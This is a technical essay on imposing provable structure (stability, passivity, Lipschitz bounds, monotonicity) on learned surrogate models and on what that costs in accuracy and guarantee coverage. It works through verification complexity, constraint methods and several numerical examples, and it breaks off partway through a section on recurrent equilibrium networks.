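# Making learned surrogate models provable: what it costs in accuracy and in the reach of the guarantee

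## Why proofs need structure, and how a learned model is given it

A surrogate model is a model fitted to data that engineers use in place of a real system or a costly computation. It runs quickly, but fitting it to data doesn't guarantee sensible outputs on untested inputs. To get such a guarantee, engineers usually force the model to have a mathematical structure, such as stability or a cap on its sensitivity, from which they can prove the behaviour they want. This restriction can make the model less accurate, and the proof may cover fewer situations than the user would like. The structure and the way the engineer imposes it determine whether these drawbacks occur and how large they are.

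A structural simulation can compute the stress in each part of an aircraft from the loads on it, but it is too slow to run on the flight history of a whole fleet, so maintenance programmes often assume the same wear for every aircraft. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes research prototypes at Airbus that replace the simulation with a surrogate, a small neural network that computes 81 stresses from 216 loads using two hidden layers of 165 neurons.

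Circuit designers have fitted surrogates since at least the 1950s. An engineer who buys an amplifier from another firm cannot see inside it, but can measure its response at a series of frequencies. *Vector Fitting* (Triverio, 2019) explains the method of that name, which finds a ratio of two polynomials that matches those measurements. The engineer then converts the ratio into differential equations or an equivalent circuit and runs the result in an ordinary simulator.

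Control engineers do something similar with a "plant", their word for the system a controller steers. In *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the plant is a pendulum whose angle φ obeys φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ + u, where u is the control input. The researchers apply random inputs, record the motion and train a network to reproduce it. An engineer can then design a controller using the network instead of the pendulum.

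A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original, under a stated error measure and over a stated domain. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) formalizes this with the δ-surrogate, which predicts a chosen quantity to within δ of the value the original gives.

### Testing and proof

Test error is an average over chosen inputs. Infinitely many models can match the same test results and differ elsewhere, so a low error cannot rule out bad behaviour at an untested input. Denser sampling helps little in high dimensions. Airbus used to check its networks by sampling at random around a given input, but with 216 loads, trying every combination of just the highest and lowest value of each would take 2²¹⁶ runs, about 10⁶⁵.

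A small circuit shows how a good fit can hide a fault. Sivaranjani and colleagues simulate a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor in series, drive them with a decaying oscillation, add a little noise and fit a linear model. The fit score is 95.81%. The real circuit is passive: it cannot give out more energy than it was supplied and had stored. The fitted model is not. Working out its response from the published matrices locates the trouble at low frequency. Under a constant voltage of 1 the model settles at a current of about −0.046, which means that it feeds power back into the source for ever, while in the real circuit the capacitor blocks the current entirely. The training signal oscillated, so it carried little information about constant voltages. (The survey also reports a 99.6% fit that loses passivity. That example is less useful, because the "true" system as printed is not passive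 either: its response at √3 radians per second is −1.5.)

The Airbus networks fail a different test. Ducoffe and colleagues check whether every stress prediction stays within 5% of its original value when each load moves by up to 5%, with a fixed tolerance for small stresses. They found violations at 442 of 1,000 test points for a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the data), and at 448 for one trained for 500. They note that longer training improves accuracy, but it did not remove the violations. The simulation itself might also fail this test, because a stress that results from large loads nearly cancelling can shift by more than 5% when each load moves independently.

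### Why exact verification is hard

Proving that no violation exists near a point requires reasoning about all the nearby inputs at once. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a violation exists. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so the Airbus network, which has 330 ReLUs, has up to 2³³⁰.

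No known method avoids this blow-up in every case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. If the output constraints describe a failure, showing that no such input exists is a proof of safety. They argued that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

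Their argument translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true/false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to make every clause true. If the three terms in a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. The final layer adds up these results, so an input solves the formula if the sum equals the number of clauses.

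The delicate step in the proof is forcing real-valued inputs to behave like 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original method allowed every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with |x − ½| − ½, built from two ReLUs, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The theorem still holds with this change. They also showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound.

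Narrow networks are not, in general, easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single real input and four neurons per layer. The problem is easy at width 1 and remains open at widths 2 and 3. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a ReLU network robust is co-NP-complete.

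These are worst-case results, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The time depended heavily on the size of the region. Around one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

A verification method is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Bound propagation, which pushes sets of possible values through the network layer by layer, is sound but incomplete. It encloses the outputs in a set that is usually too large, so it returns "unknown" when that set touches the forbidden zone. On the 2-epoch Airbus network, bound propagation took 3.3 seconds to prove 554 of the 558 points that are in fact robust, while a complete solver took 267 seconds to settle all 1,000 points. Ducoffe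 and colleagues cut the total to 16.6 seconds by first searching for violations, then propagating bounds, and using the complete solver only on the points still undecided.

### What structure makes provable

Structure replaces this search with a general argument. If a model is stable, its trajectories stay near a resting point after any small enough disturbance, so they don't have to be simulated one by one. If it is passive, connecting it to any other passive parts cannot create energy. If its Lipschitz constant is at most L, moving an input by a distance r moves the output by at most L·r, so one evaluation bounds the output over a whole ball of inputs. If it is monotone, its outputs at the lowest and highest corners of a box of inputs bound its outputs everywhere in the box.

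The original has some of these properties itself. A circuit of resistors, inductors and capacitors is passive, and *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) studies an aircraft simulation whose output never falls when any of its six inputs rises. In other cases the engineer imposes the property because it makes a proof possible, whether or not the original has it.

### Four ways to impose it

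The least restrictive method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model departs from the property. This reduces accuracy and does not guarantee the property, so the engineer still has to spend time verifying the trained model. A penalty can, however, make verification easier. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues penalised negative weights, because bound propagation is tighter when the weights in a layer share a sign. This improved verification considerably with a small loss of accuracy and robustness, but beyond a certain point the losses became prohibitive.

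Constraint by construction means writing the model so that every parameter setting has the property. The guarantee then holds before training starts and at every step after. This leaves a smaller family of models, which may not include the best one, and often adds computation to each training step. It also requires a suitable formula for each property and each type of model, and for many combinations nobody has derived one.

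Repair after training starts from the best unrestricted fit and changes it as little as possible until the property holds. Sivaranjani and colleagues explain that engineers often prefer this because imposing a hard constraint during the fit can bias the model in ways they do not control. If the repair problem has a solution, the property is guaranteed, and the difference between the two models is what is given up for it. For the series circuit, changing two output coefficients by 0.0001 and 0.0025 made the model passive and lowered the fit from 95.81% to 95.23%. It also brought the false steady current to zero, within rounding. However, the repair minimizes the change in the coefficients, which does not necessarily minimize the loss of fidelity.

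The last option is a simpler model class. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that verification reduces to linear programming if a network's only activation function is the identity. An eigenvalue calculation decides whether a linear dynamic model is stable. Linearity makes such properties quick to check, but the model may still lack them. The non-passive circuit model, for example, was already linear. A linear model also loses accuracy wherever the original is strongly nonlinear. A linear pendulum model replaces sin φ with φ, which is harmless at small angles but overstates gravity's pull by a factor of 2.4 at 120°. Koopman models recover some accuracy by tracking extra functions of the state, chosen so that together they evolve nearly linearly. They are exact only if those functions form a closed set under the dynamics.

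### One weight matrix, three treatments

Suppose a one-layer model y = Wx has two inputs and two outputs, and the matrix that best fits the data is W* = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first input and halves the second. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is 2, but the norm must be at most 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, changing the entries of W* increases the mean squared error by the sum of the squared changes.

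| Treatment | Diagonal entries | Spectral norm | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 1.26, 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Rescaling after training | 1, 0.25 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Cayley parameterisation | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) collects these formulas, among others, for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The penalty, (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², is the squared distance of WᵀW from the identity matrix, weighted by β/2. It gives the lowest error of the three treatments, but only because it does not meet the requirement. Raising β to 10 lowers the norm to 1.04, but no finite β brings it to 1, because there the penalty has zero slope while the fitting error still falls as the entry grows.

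Rescaling divides W by its norm. The result meets the limit exactly, but the second entry shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, although it was already within the limit. Capping only the first entry would give diag(1, 0.5) and an error of 1.00, the smallest possible for any matrix within the limit. Rescaling also depends on computing the norm correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that the usual shortcut, the power method, approaches the norm from below. Here, one step starting from equal components estimates the norm as 1.46 instead of 2. Dividing by 1.46 leaves a matrix with norm 1.37, which is over the limit even though the user would believe it was within it.

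The Cayley parameterisation trains a free matrix θ and uses W = (I − θ + θᵀ)(I + θ − θᵀ)⁻¹. In two dimensions this is a rotation for every θ, so its norm is always 1. But a rotation cannot shrink anything, and the closest one to W* is the identity, which doubles the second diagonal entry. A less rigid construction divides θ by its norm during training instead of afterwards. The optimiser can then compensate by choosing θ = diag(2, 1), and the result is again diag(1, 0.5).

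For the two treatments that meet the limit, 1.00 of the error comes from the limit, because the best fit stretches one input by a factor of 2 and no permitted model can do that. The remainder, 0.06 for rescaling and 0.25 for Cayley, comes from the method. If the best fit were diag(0.9, 0.5), the limit would add no error, but the Cayley version would still add 0.26.

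## What is lost: four different costs

The limit itself and the method of imposing it each cause a loss, and trying to prove something about the real system adds two more. The certificate may fail at inputs where the property holds, and any error in the surrogate reduces the proof's margin. Each of the four losses has its own remedy (a looser limit, better training, a sharper certificate or a more accurate model), so it helps to know which one is responsible.

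### Guarantee coverage

Call the real system f and the surrogate g, and take the property "the output is at least zero". The margin m(x) is the amount by which g provably satisfies the property at input x, so a proof that g(x) ≥ 0.3 gives a margin of 0.3. Let e(x) be an upper bound on the error |f(x) − g(x)|. Then f(x) ≥ g(x) − e(x) ≥ m(x) − e(x), and the proof carries over to the real system wherever m(x) exceeds e(x). Guarantee coverage is the probability of this when x follows a stated distribution D:

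C = P[m(x) > e(x)], x ∼ D

An average test error cannot serve as e(x), because the argument needs a bound at each input. (One way to get such a bound is to combine errors at sample points with a Lipschitz constant, though *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) notes that this fails where the system jumps.)

The proved region is different because it concerns only the surrogate. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces a camera with a network that draws the image for each physical state, then computes from which starting states a controller meets its specification. For CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the method proves whether the controller meets the specification for 91.8% of the starting states by volume. That figure includes states that provably violate the specification, and all the proofs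 apply to the control loop with the artificial camera. To get guarantee coverage from it, one would have to exclude the violating states and check that the margin for each remaining state exceeds the effect of the artificial camera's error.

Coverage also depends on D. Power-grid operators routinely check whether the grid would stay within its thermal limits if any single component failed. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) examines a shortcut in which a fast surrogate scores each failure and the operator skips the full check when the score is below a threshold calibrated on past data. The method was set to tolerate violations in up to 15% of the skipped cases, but the actual rate was higher on two of three test grids. If a learned controller pushes the grid into a more stressed state, the same score corresponds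 to a higher risk. A proof at a given input still holds after such a shift, but the share of inputs with a proof can change, and an error bound estimated from old data can become wrong.

Statisticians use "coverage" for something else. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), it is the probability that a fitted model is consistent with a new test case from the same distribution. This probability can help establish e(x), but it doesn't involve a property or a margin.

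### A clipped line

Let f(x) = clip(3x, −1, 1) on [−1, 1], with all inputs equally likely. This function is −1 up to x = −1/3, rises with slope 3 until it reaches 1 at x = 1/3, and then stays at 1. The model must have a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1, so it cannot rise that steeply.

Suppose a model g is never wrong by more than ε. For any two inputs, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |g(x) − g(y)| + 2ε ≤ L|x − y| + 2ε, and therefore

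ε ≥ ½ · max over x, y of ( |f(x) − f(y)| − L|x − y| ).

The worst pair is the two ends of the slope, x = 1/3 and y = −1/3. The outputs there differ by 2 and the inputs by 2/3, so ε ≥ ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. The model g(x) = x achieves this bound, with its largest errors at those two points.

del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019), in *Box-constrained monotone $L_\infty$-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing*, prove that some model always achieves the bound. They take the largest L-Lipschitz function that lies below f and the smallest that lies above it, and average the two. Here these are max(−1, x − 2/3) and min(1, x + 2/3). Their average equals x on the middle third and has slope ½ outside it, so the best model in this sense is not unique. However, g(x) = x also has the smallest mean squared error, 4/27. By symmetry the best fit passes through the origin,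 and from there g climbs towards f as fast as the limit allows.

The table compares g with f itself, used as a perfect but unrestricted surrogate, and with x/2, which stands for a disappointing training run.

| | f itself, L = 3 | g(x) = x, L = 1 | x/2, L = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Inputs given the right sign | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign really stable at radius 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
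| Sign certified stable at radius 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Inputs where f is proved nonnegative | 50% | 16.7% | 0% |

The certificate in the fourth row uses the fact that a model h with Lipschitz constant L cannot change sign within a distance |h(x)|/L of x. For f this distance is at most 1/3, so no input can be certified at radius 0.5. For g it is |x|, so half of the inputs can be.

In the last row, using f as its own surrogate gives no error, and the proof of nonnegativity covers every x ≥ 0. With g, the proof covers only x ≥ 2/3, because the error bound is 2/3. No other 1-Lipschitz model with a constant error bound can extend the proof below 2/3. Subtracting the bound from such a model gives a 1-Lipschitz function that never exceeds f, and the largest such function, max(−1, x − 2/3), is negative for x < 2/3.

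### Telling the costs apart

The error of 2/3 arises because the allowed class excludes the target, so training cannot reduce it. The same formula can be used to test real data. For two measurements, it subtracts L times the distance between the inputs from the difference between the outputs, then halves the result. If this is large for some pair, every model in the class must miss at least one of the two measurements by that much. Noise can also produce a large value, so one such pair is weak evidence about the system.

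*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) gives an upper limit: constraining a model's dependence on an input loses no more accuracy than dropping that input would. A model that ignores an input is automatically monotone and Lipschitz in it. The best constrained model is therefore at least as good as the best model without that input. For the clipped line, dropping x leaves a constant with an error of 1, compared with 2/3 under the constraint. In one of the paper's examples, the loss was 0.0179 and the limit was 0.0427. A small loss can be misleading, though. Latitude and longitude alone achieved 92.9% of the full model's score, and including them made the loss from the same monotonicity constraint 7.3 times smaller, because the constrained inputs hardly mattered any more.

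In classification, one can sometimes show that a suitable model exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images with different labels come to each other. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest such pair in the training data differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so the regions it can reach around two such images do not overlap. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is then both accurate and robust, and its scores can be distances, which have a small Lipschitz constant. The same held for three other datasets, apart from a handful of duplicates and noisy images. Accuracy and robustness therefore need not conflict on the images they measured, but this does not provide a way to learn the classifier,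 since nobody knows the distance from a new image to the set of all possible cat images.

Building the network from layers of norm at most 1 does not, in principle, exclude any further maps. Goujon (2026) proved in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz map, though they may need to be very deep.

Training cost is the gap between the best model in the class and the one that training finds. For x/2 it adds 1/6 to the worst-case error, which eliminates the remaining coverage because x/2 never reaches 5/6. Training cost can be detected by finding a better model in the same class. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, did this by training 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. One network classified almost all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly with a certified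 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. The networks did much worse on test images. The class therefore contains networks that fit the training data robustly, and the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem in which this difficulty is extreme. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to +1 or −1, which determine the label through an arbitrary rule, plus a tiny last coordinate whose sign is the label. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but a small perturbation erases that coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which requires training on a large share of the 2^(d−1) combinations. CIFAR-10 partly resembles this problem. An ordinary network reached about 85% accuracy using only directions that carry 2% of the variance in the images, and a robust classifier can make little use of such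 faint signals. Doubling the training data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that limited capacity, rather than the data, keeps Lipschitz networks from learning large margins. It is hard to see capacity as the main limit at present, given the near-perfect fit on the training images, although Prach and Lampert themselves expect larger networks to help once there is much more data. The training method matters as well. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small networks that have different Lipschitz bounds but both score about 45% on CIFAR-10, so the higher bound was not needed for that accuracy. Attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the network with the lower bound.

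Conservatism appears in the table as the difference between the third and fourth rows. The signs of f and g agree everywhere and are stable on the same half of the inputs, but the Lipschitz certificate certifies all of these inputs for g and none for f, because it applies the slope of f's steep middle section to the flat parts too. One can test for conservatism by keeping the model fixed and changing the certificate. Since f never decreases, evaluating it at x − 0.5 and x + 0.5 shows whether its sign changes between those points, and this check certifies the full 50%. A loose Lipschitz constant also makes a certificate conservative. For the third model, x/2, using the permitted limit of 1 instead of the actual constant of ½ would reduce the certified share from 50% to 0%.

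A large network's true robust accuracy is usually unknown, but it lies between two measurable figures. It is at least the certified robust accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, because attacks can miss perturbations that cause mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists both figures for several CIFAR-10 networks. One had 65.8% accuracy under attack and 62.6% certified accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, so conservatism lowered its certified accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Another, trained using interval bounds, had 35.4% and 35.3% at 8/255. Its certificate was almost exact, but it classified only 48.9% of unmodified images correctly, so most of its loss came from the class of network or the training.

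Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable only if they refer to the same perturbations. The paper's own network has 70.6% certified accuracy and 68.8% accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if the perturbations were the same. The certificate covers a total (Euclidean) change of 36/255, whereas the attack can change all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255, a total of about 111/255.

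*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that Lipschitz certificates tend to be pessimistic because they allow for every output within distance L·r, even though some of those outputs may be unreachable from any permitted input. Better certificates can help without retraining. In randomized smoothing, a classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a Lipschitz assumption to the usual certificate, which brings certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack, though the paper presents its comparison as an approximation, not an exact guarantee.

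For dynamic systems, Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons a set of starting states can remain unsettled. A mixed set contains both good and bad states, so no certificate can settle it as a whole. A loose set is entirely good or entirely bad, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it. For CartPole, choosing more carefully where to split these sets reduced the unsettled share from 21.88% to 8.18% with the same model and time budget, so the difference came from the verification procedure.

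Model error is the cost when the proof about g is sound and sharp but too little of it carries over to f. Setting e(x) to zero while keeping the model and its certificate tests for this cost. For g(x) = x, coverage then rises from 16.7% to 50%. A sharper error bound recovers part of the loss. With the exact error at each input instead of the constant 2/3, the proof works from x = ½ and coverage is 25%. If the engineer also knows that g never overestimates f for positive x, coverage returns to the full 50%, even though g is no more accurate.

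A proof of contraction, the convergence of trajectories from different starting states, is sensitive to errors in the slopes of the dynamics as well as in their values. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) starts from a certified margin of 0.0386 and adds an error of scale δ to the dynamics. Errors in the values reduce the margin by 1.87 × 1.42δ, and errors in the slopes reduce it by 2 × 5.94 × 1.23δ. The proof therefore holds only for δ below 0.00224, and slope errors account for about 85% of the reduction. Measurements stayed below the theoretical bound throughout, so this transfer step is conservative too.

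Error can also grow with distance. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) considers a linear approximation to a margin that starts at m₀ and initially falls at a rate of at most G, with curvature of at most K. At distance r, the true margin is at least m₀ − Gr − (K/2)r². With m₀ = G = 1 and K = 2, the system appears safe up to a distance of 1 under the linear model alone, but the bound proves safety only up to about 0.62.

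A surrogate can even predict its own variables exactly and still be useless for proving the property. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, describe a system with two state variables, of which the surrogate keeps only one. It predicts that variable perfectly while the other grows without limit and makes the system unsafe, so e(x) is zero for the variable in the model but unbounded for safety. They prove that if the missing variable settles down instead, the safety value can fall below zero only by a limited amount. That limit has one term for model error and another for how much safety varies among states that the surrogate represents identically.

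### When accuracy and coverage both shrink

Engineers often assume that adding structure reduces both accuracy and coverage. It does in the clipped-line example, if accuracy means worst-case error and the property is that f is nonnegative. The error rises from 0 to 2/3, and coverage falls from 50% to 16.7%. This result depends on a target that is too steep for the class and an unrestricted model that is accurate and has its own proof.

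How much accuracy is lost also depends on how it is measured. All three models in the table give every input the right sign, so they lose no classification accuracy. Dividing f by 3 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. *LiST* (2026) likewise uses the fact that dividing a network classifier's scores by a constant divides its Lipschitz constant by the same amount. A Lipschitz limit of 1 therefore need not reduce classification accuracy, but it does restrict how large the margins can be.

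If the target already has the required structure, the class excludes only wrong models. With a limit of 3 instead of 1, the class includes f, so the unavoidable error is zero. The series circuit is a practical case because the real circuit is passive. Its repaired model fits 0.58 points worse because of the repair method and noise in the data, not because of the passivity requirement.

A constraint can also improve both accuracy and coverage by preventing overfitting. Suppose the real system is f(x) = x, and noisy measurements give −0.1 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. The unrestricted fit, 3x − 0.1, passes through both points but is wrong by 2.1 at x = −1. Limiting the slope to 1 gives g(x) = x, which misses both measurements by 0.1 but matches the system exactly. Coverage for "f is nonnegative" rises from 13% to 50%. The noise here happens to cancel, so real gains will usually be smaller. *A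 Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) found a milder version of this effect on a two-dimensional task. Its constrained network had 91.2% accuracy and a certified Lipschitz bound 80% lower than an ordinary network's, and its method gave the highest accuracy on inputs with added noise.

Finally, a constraint cannot shrink coverage if the unrestricted model had no useful certificate. Brau and colleagues plot the gap between the two highest scores of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, so it was more robust there than ResNet-56. In the clipped-line example, by contrast, the constraint made stability easier to prove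 but did not increase it.

The rise from 0% to 50% in certified sign stability also applies only to g, which is enough if g is the classifier in use. If g stands in for f, the proof requires |g| to exceed 2/3 throughout a neighbourhood of radius 0.5, but every such neighbourhood contains a point where |g| is at most 0.5. Guarantee coverage for the stability of f's sign is therefore 0%, the same as the Lipschitz certificate gave for f directly.

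## Stability and contraction in models of dynamic systems

A model of a dynamic system predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to compute the one after, so small errors can build up. Suppose the real system is x⁺ = 0.99x, where x⁺ is the state one step later, and the fitted model is x⁺ = 1.01x. Each one-step prediction is off by about 2%, but after 100 steps the real state has shrunk to 37% of its starting value while the model's has grown to 270%.

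Engineers often fit such models by minimising the one-step error. In *Convex Parameterizations and Fidelity Bounds for Nonlinear Identification and Reduced-Order Modelling*, Tobenkin, Manchester and Megretski (2017) warn that this error has no general connection with the error over a long simulation. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) note that a fitted model can also be unstable when the system that produced the data is stable.

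### A stable model that a simple test rejects

A linear model x⁺ = Ax is stable if every trajectory decays to zero, which happens exactly when all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1. Take the two-state model

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the model is stable. But a state that starts at (0, 1) grows before it decays, with length 1, 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63 at successive steps.

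A common sufficient condition for stability is that the spectral norm of A is below 1, so that every step shortens every state. The model here is stable but fails this test because its norm is 2.12. Replacing A with the closest matrix that has a norm of 1 reduces the coupling from 2 to 0.94. If the states are uncorrelated with unit variance, this adds 1.25 to the mean squared one-step error, all of it due to the conservatism of the test.

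Measuring length differently readmits the model. With the weighted length √(x₁² + 16x₂²), the same trajectory has lengths 4, 2.83, 2.24, 1.58 and 1.03, and no state shrinks by a factor weaker than 0.81 per step. In general, one looks for a positive definite matrix P such that

AᵀPA − P ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. This is a linear matrix inequality: for a given A, the unknown P enters linearly, and standard solvers can find it. The function V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every trajectory. The spectral norm test is the special case where P is the identity. For linear models, a suitable P exists whenever the model is stable, so choosing P freely removes the conservatism entirely. The resulting guarantee allows for the temporary growth: in ordinary length, a state is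 at most 4 × 0.81ᵗ times its starting size after t steps.

Fitting is harder than checking, because A and P are then both unknown and the inequality contains their product. The set of stable matrices is also not convex. The matrix above and its transpose are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5.

### From one resting point to all trajectories

Stability and contraction are different properties in a nonlinear model. A Lyapunov function around a resting point proves stability, meaning that trajectories return to that point. Contraction is stronger and requires any two trajectories with the same input to converge exponentially, whatever the input is. Formally, if the trajectories start at a and b, the distance between them after t steps is at most Kαᵗ|a − b|, for some K > 0 and some α below 1. The two properties coincide in a linear model because the difference between two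 trajectories obeys the same equation as a single trajectory.

Contraction suits surrogates that will simulate untested inputs, because the effect of a wrong initial state fades at a known rate. But it excludes many systems, since under a constant input a contracting model has only one resting point and cannot sustain an oscillation. A pendulum with friction can rest hanging down or balanced upright, so it is not contracting. An engineer could still try to certify it near the lower position, but would then have to establish how large a region the proof covers.

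The test used for contraction can also be conservative. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that many tests for recurrent networks allow activation functions to have any slope between −1 and 1, although ReLU and most other common choices never slope downwards. For example, if the slope of σ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the continuous-time model dx/dt = −x + wσ(x) is guaranteed to contract only for |w| < 1. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds for every w below 1, including −100.

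### Projecting onto a learned Lyapunov function

Manek and Kolter (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, introduced an influential way to build stability into a neural network. They train two networks together. One proposes a velocity f̂(x) for each state, and the other computes a candidate Lyapunov function V(x). The final model is

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) + αV(x)) / |∇V(x)|².

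The term inside the maximum is positive when V would fall at a rate below αV under the proposed velocity. The formula then makes the smallest change to the velocity that brings the rate up to αV. Otherwise it leaves the velocity unchanged. For example, let V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1. At the point (1, 0), a proposed velocity of (1, 2) would increase V, so the formula changes it to (−0.5, 2). The second component stays the same, and V now falls at exactly the required rate of 1.

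V must have a single minimum and no other point where its gradient is zero, because the formula breaks down at any such point. Manek and Kolter therefore use an input-convex network, whose weights are restricted so that its output is a convex function of its input. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) describes the resulting guarantee as global exponential stability, which means that the model returns to the origin from every starting state.

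The class contains systems without inputs that settle at one known point, as long as the second network can represent a Lyapunov function for them. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) adapts the idea to discrete time. If V is too high at the proposed next state, the model scales that state towards the origin. The scaling factor has a simple formula when V is convex, and the paper also gives a version for non-convex V. These methods do not guarantee contraction, because two trajectories can both end at the origin even if they move apart for a while or respond very differently to a disturbance.

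### Making the search convex

Tobenkin and colleagues handle inputs and avoid the non-convexity by writing the model implicitly, as e(x⁺) = f(x, u). In the linear case without inputs this becomes Ex⁺ = Fx, so A = E⁻¹F. Leaving out the terms for the output, their stability condition is that the block matrix

[ E + Eᵀ − P, Fᵀ ; F, P ]

is positive definite. E, F and P all enter linearly, so the permitted set is convex. To see why the condition implies stability, expand (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P) ⪰ 0, which gives EᵀP⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − P. The condition therefore ensures that EᵀP⁻¹E − FᵀP⁻¹F is positive definite, and this means that (Ex)ᵀP⁻¹(Ex) falls at every step.

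The two matrices whose average was unstable show the benefit. The first, A, can be written with E = P = diag(1, 16) and F = EA, and its transpose with E = P = diag(16, 1) and F = EAᵀ. Averaging the E's and the F's separately, then computing E⁻¹F from those averages, gives a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.12 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.62, so it is stable.

For nonlinear models, e and f are sums of chosen basis functions, such as polynomials, and the inequality applies to the difference between any two states. Tobenkin and colleagues prove that the class includes every model that is built from those functions and has a quadratic Lyapunov function showing that its trajectories converge. This covers all stable linear models, Hammerstein models, in which a fixed nonlinearity precedes stable linear dynamics, and Wiener models, in which the nonlinearity follows the linear dynamics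 and must have a finite Lipschitz constant.

Their second contribution is a convex upper bound on the simulation error, called a "fidelity bound". Simulation error is hard to minimise directly because each state depends on all the earlier ones. They instead let the whole sequence of states vary freely, add a term that depends on how far the sequence violates the model's equations, and take the maximum of the total over all sequences. The added term is zero for the sequence the model produces, so the maximum is at least as large as the true error. The bound is zero if the model generated the data. Computing the maximum over a long record takes a lot of computation, so they turn to looser bounds. The fidelity bound also applies only to the recorded inputs, so it cannot supply the error bound needed for guarantee coverage.

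### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Solving matrix inequalities during training is too slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues removed the need for it with the recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, which connects a linear system to a set of activation functions σ:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + bₓ, w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + bᵥ).

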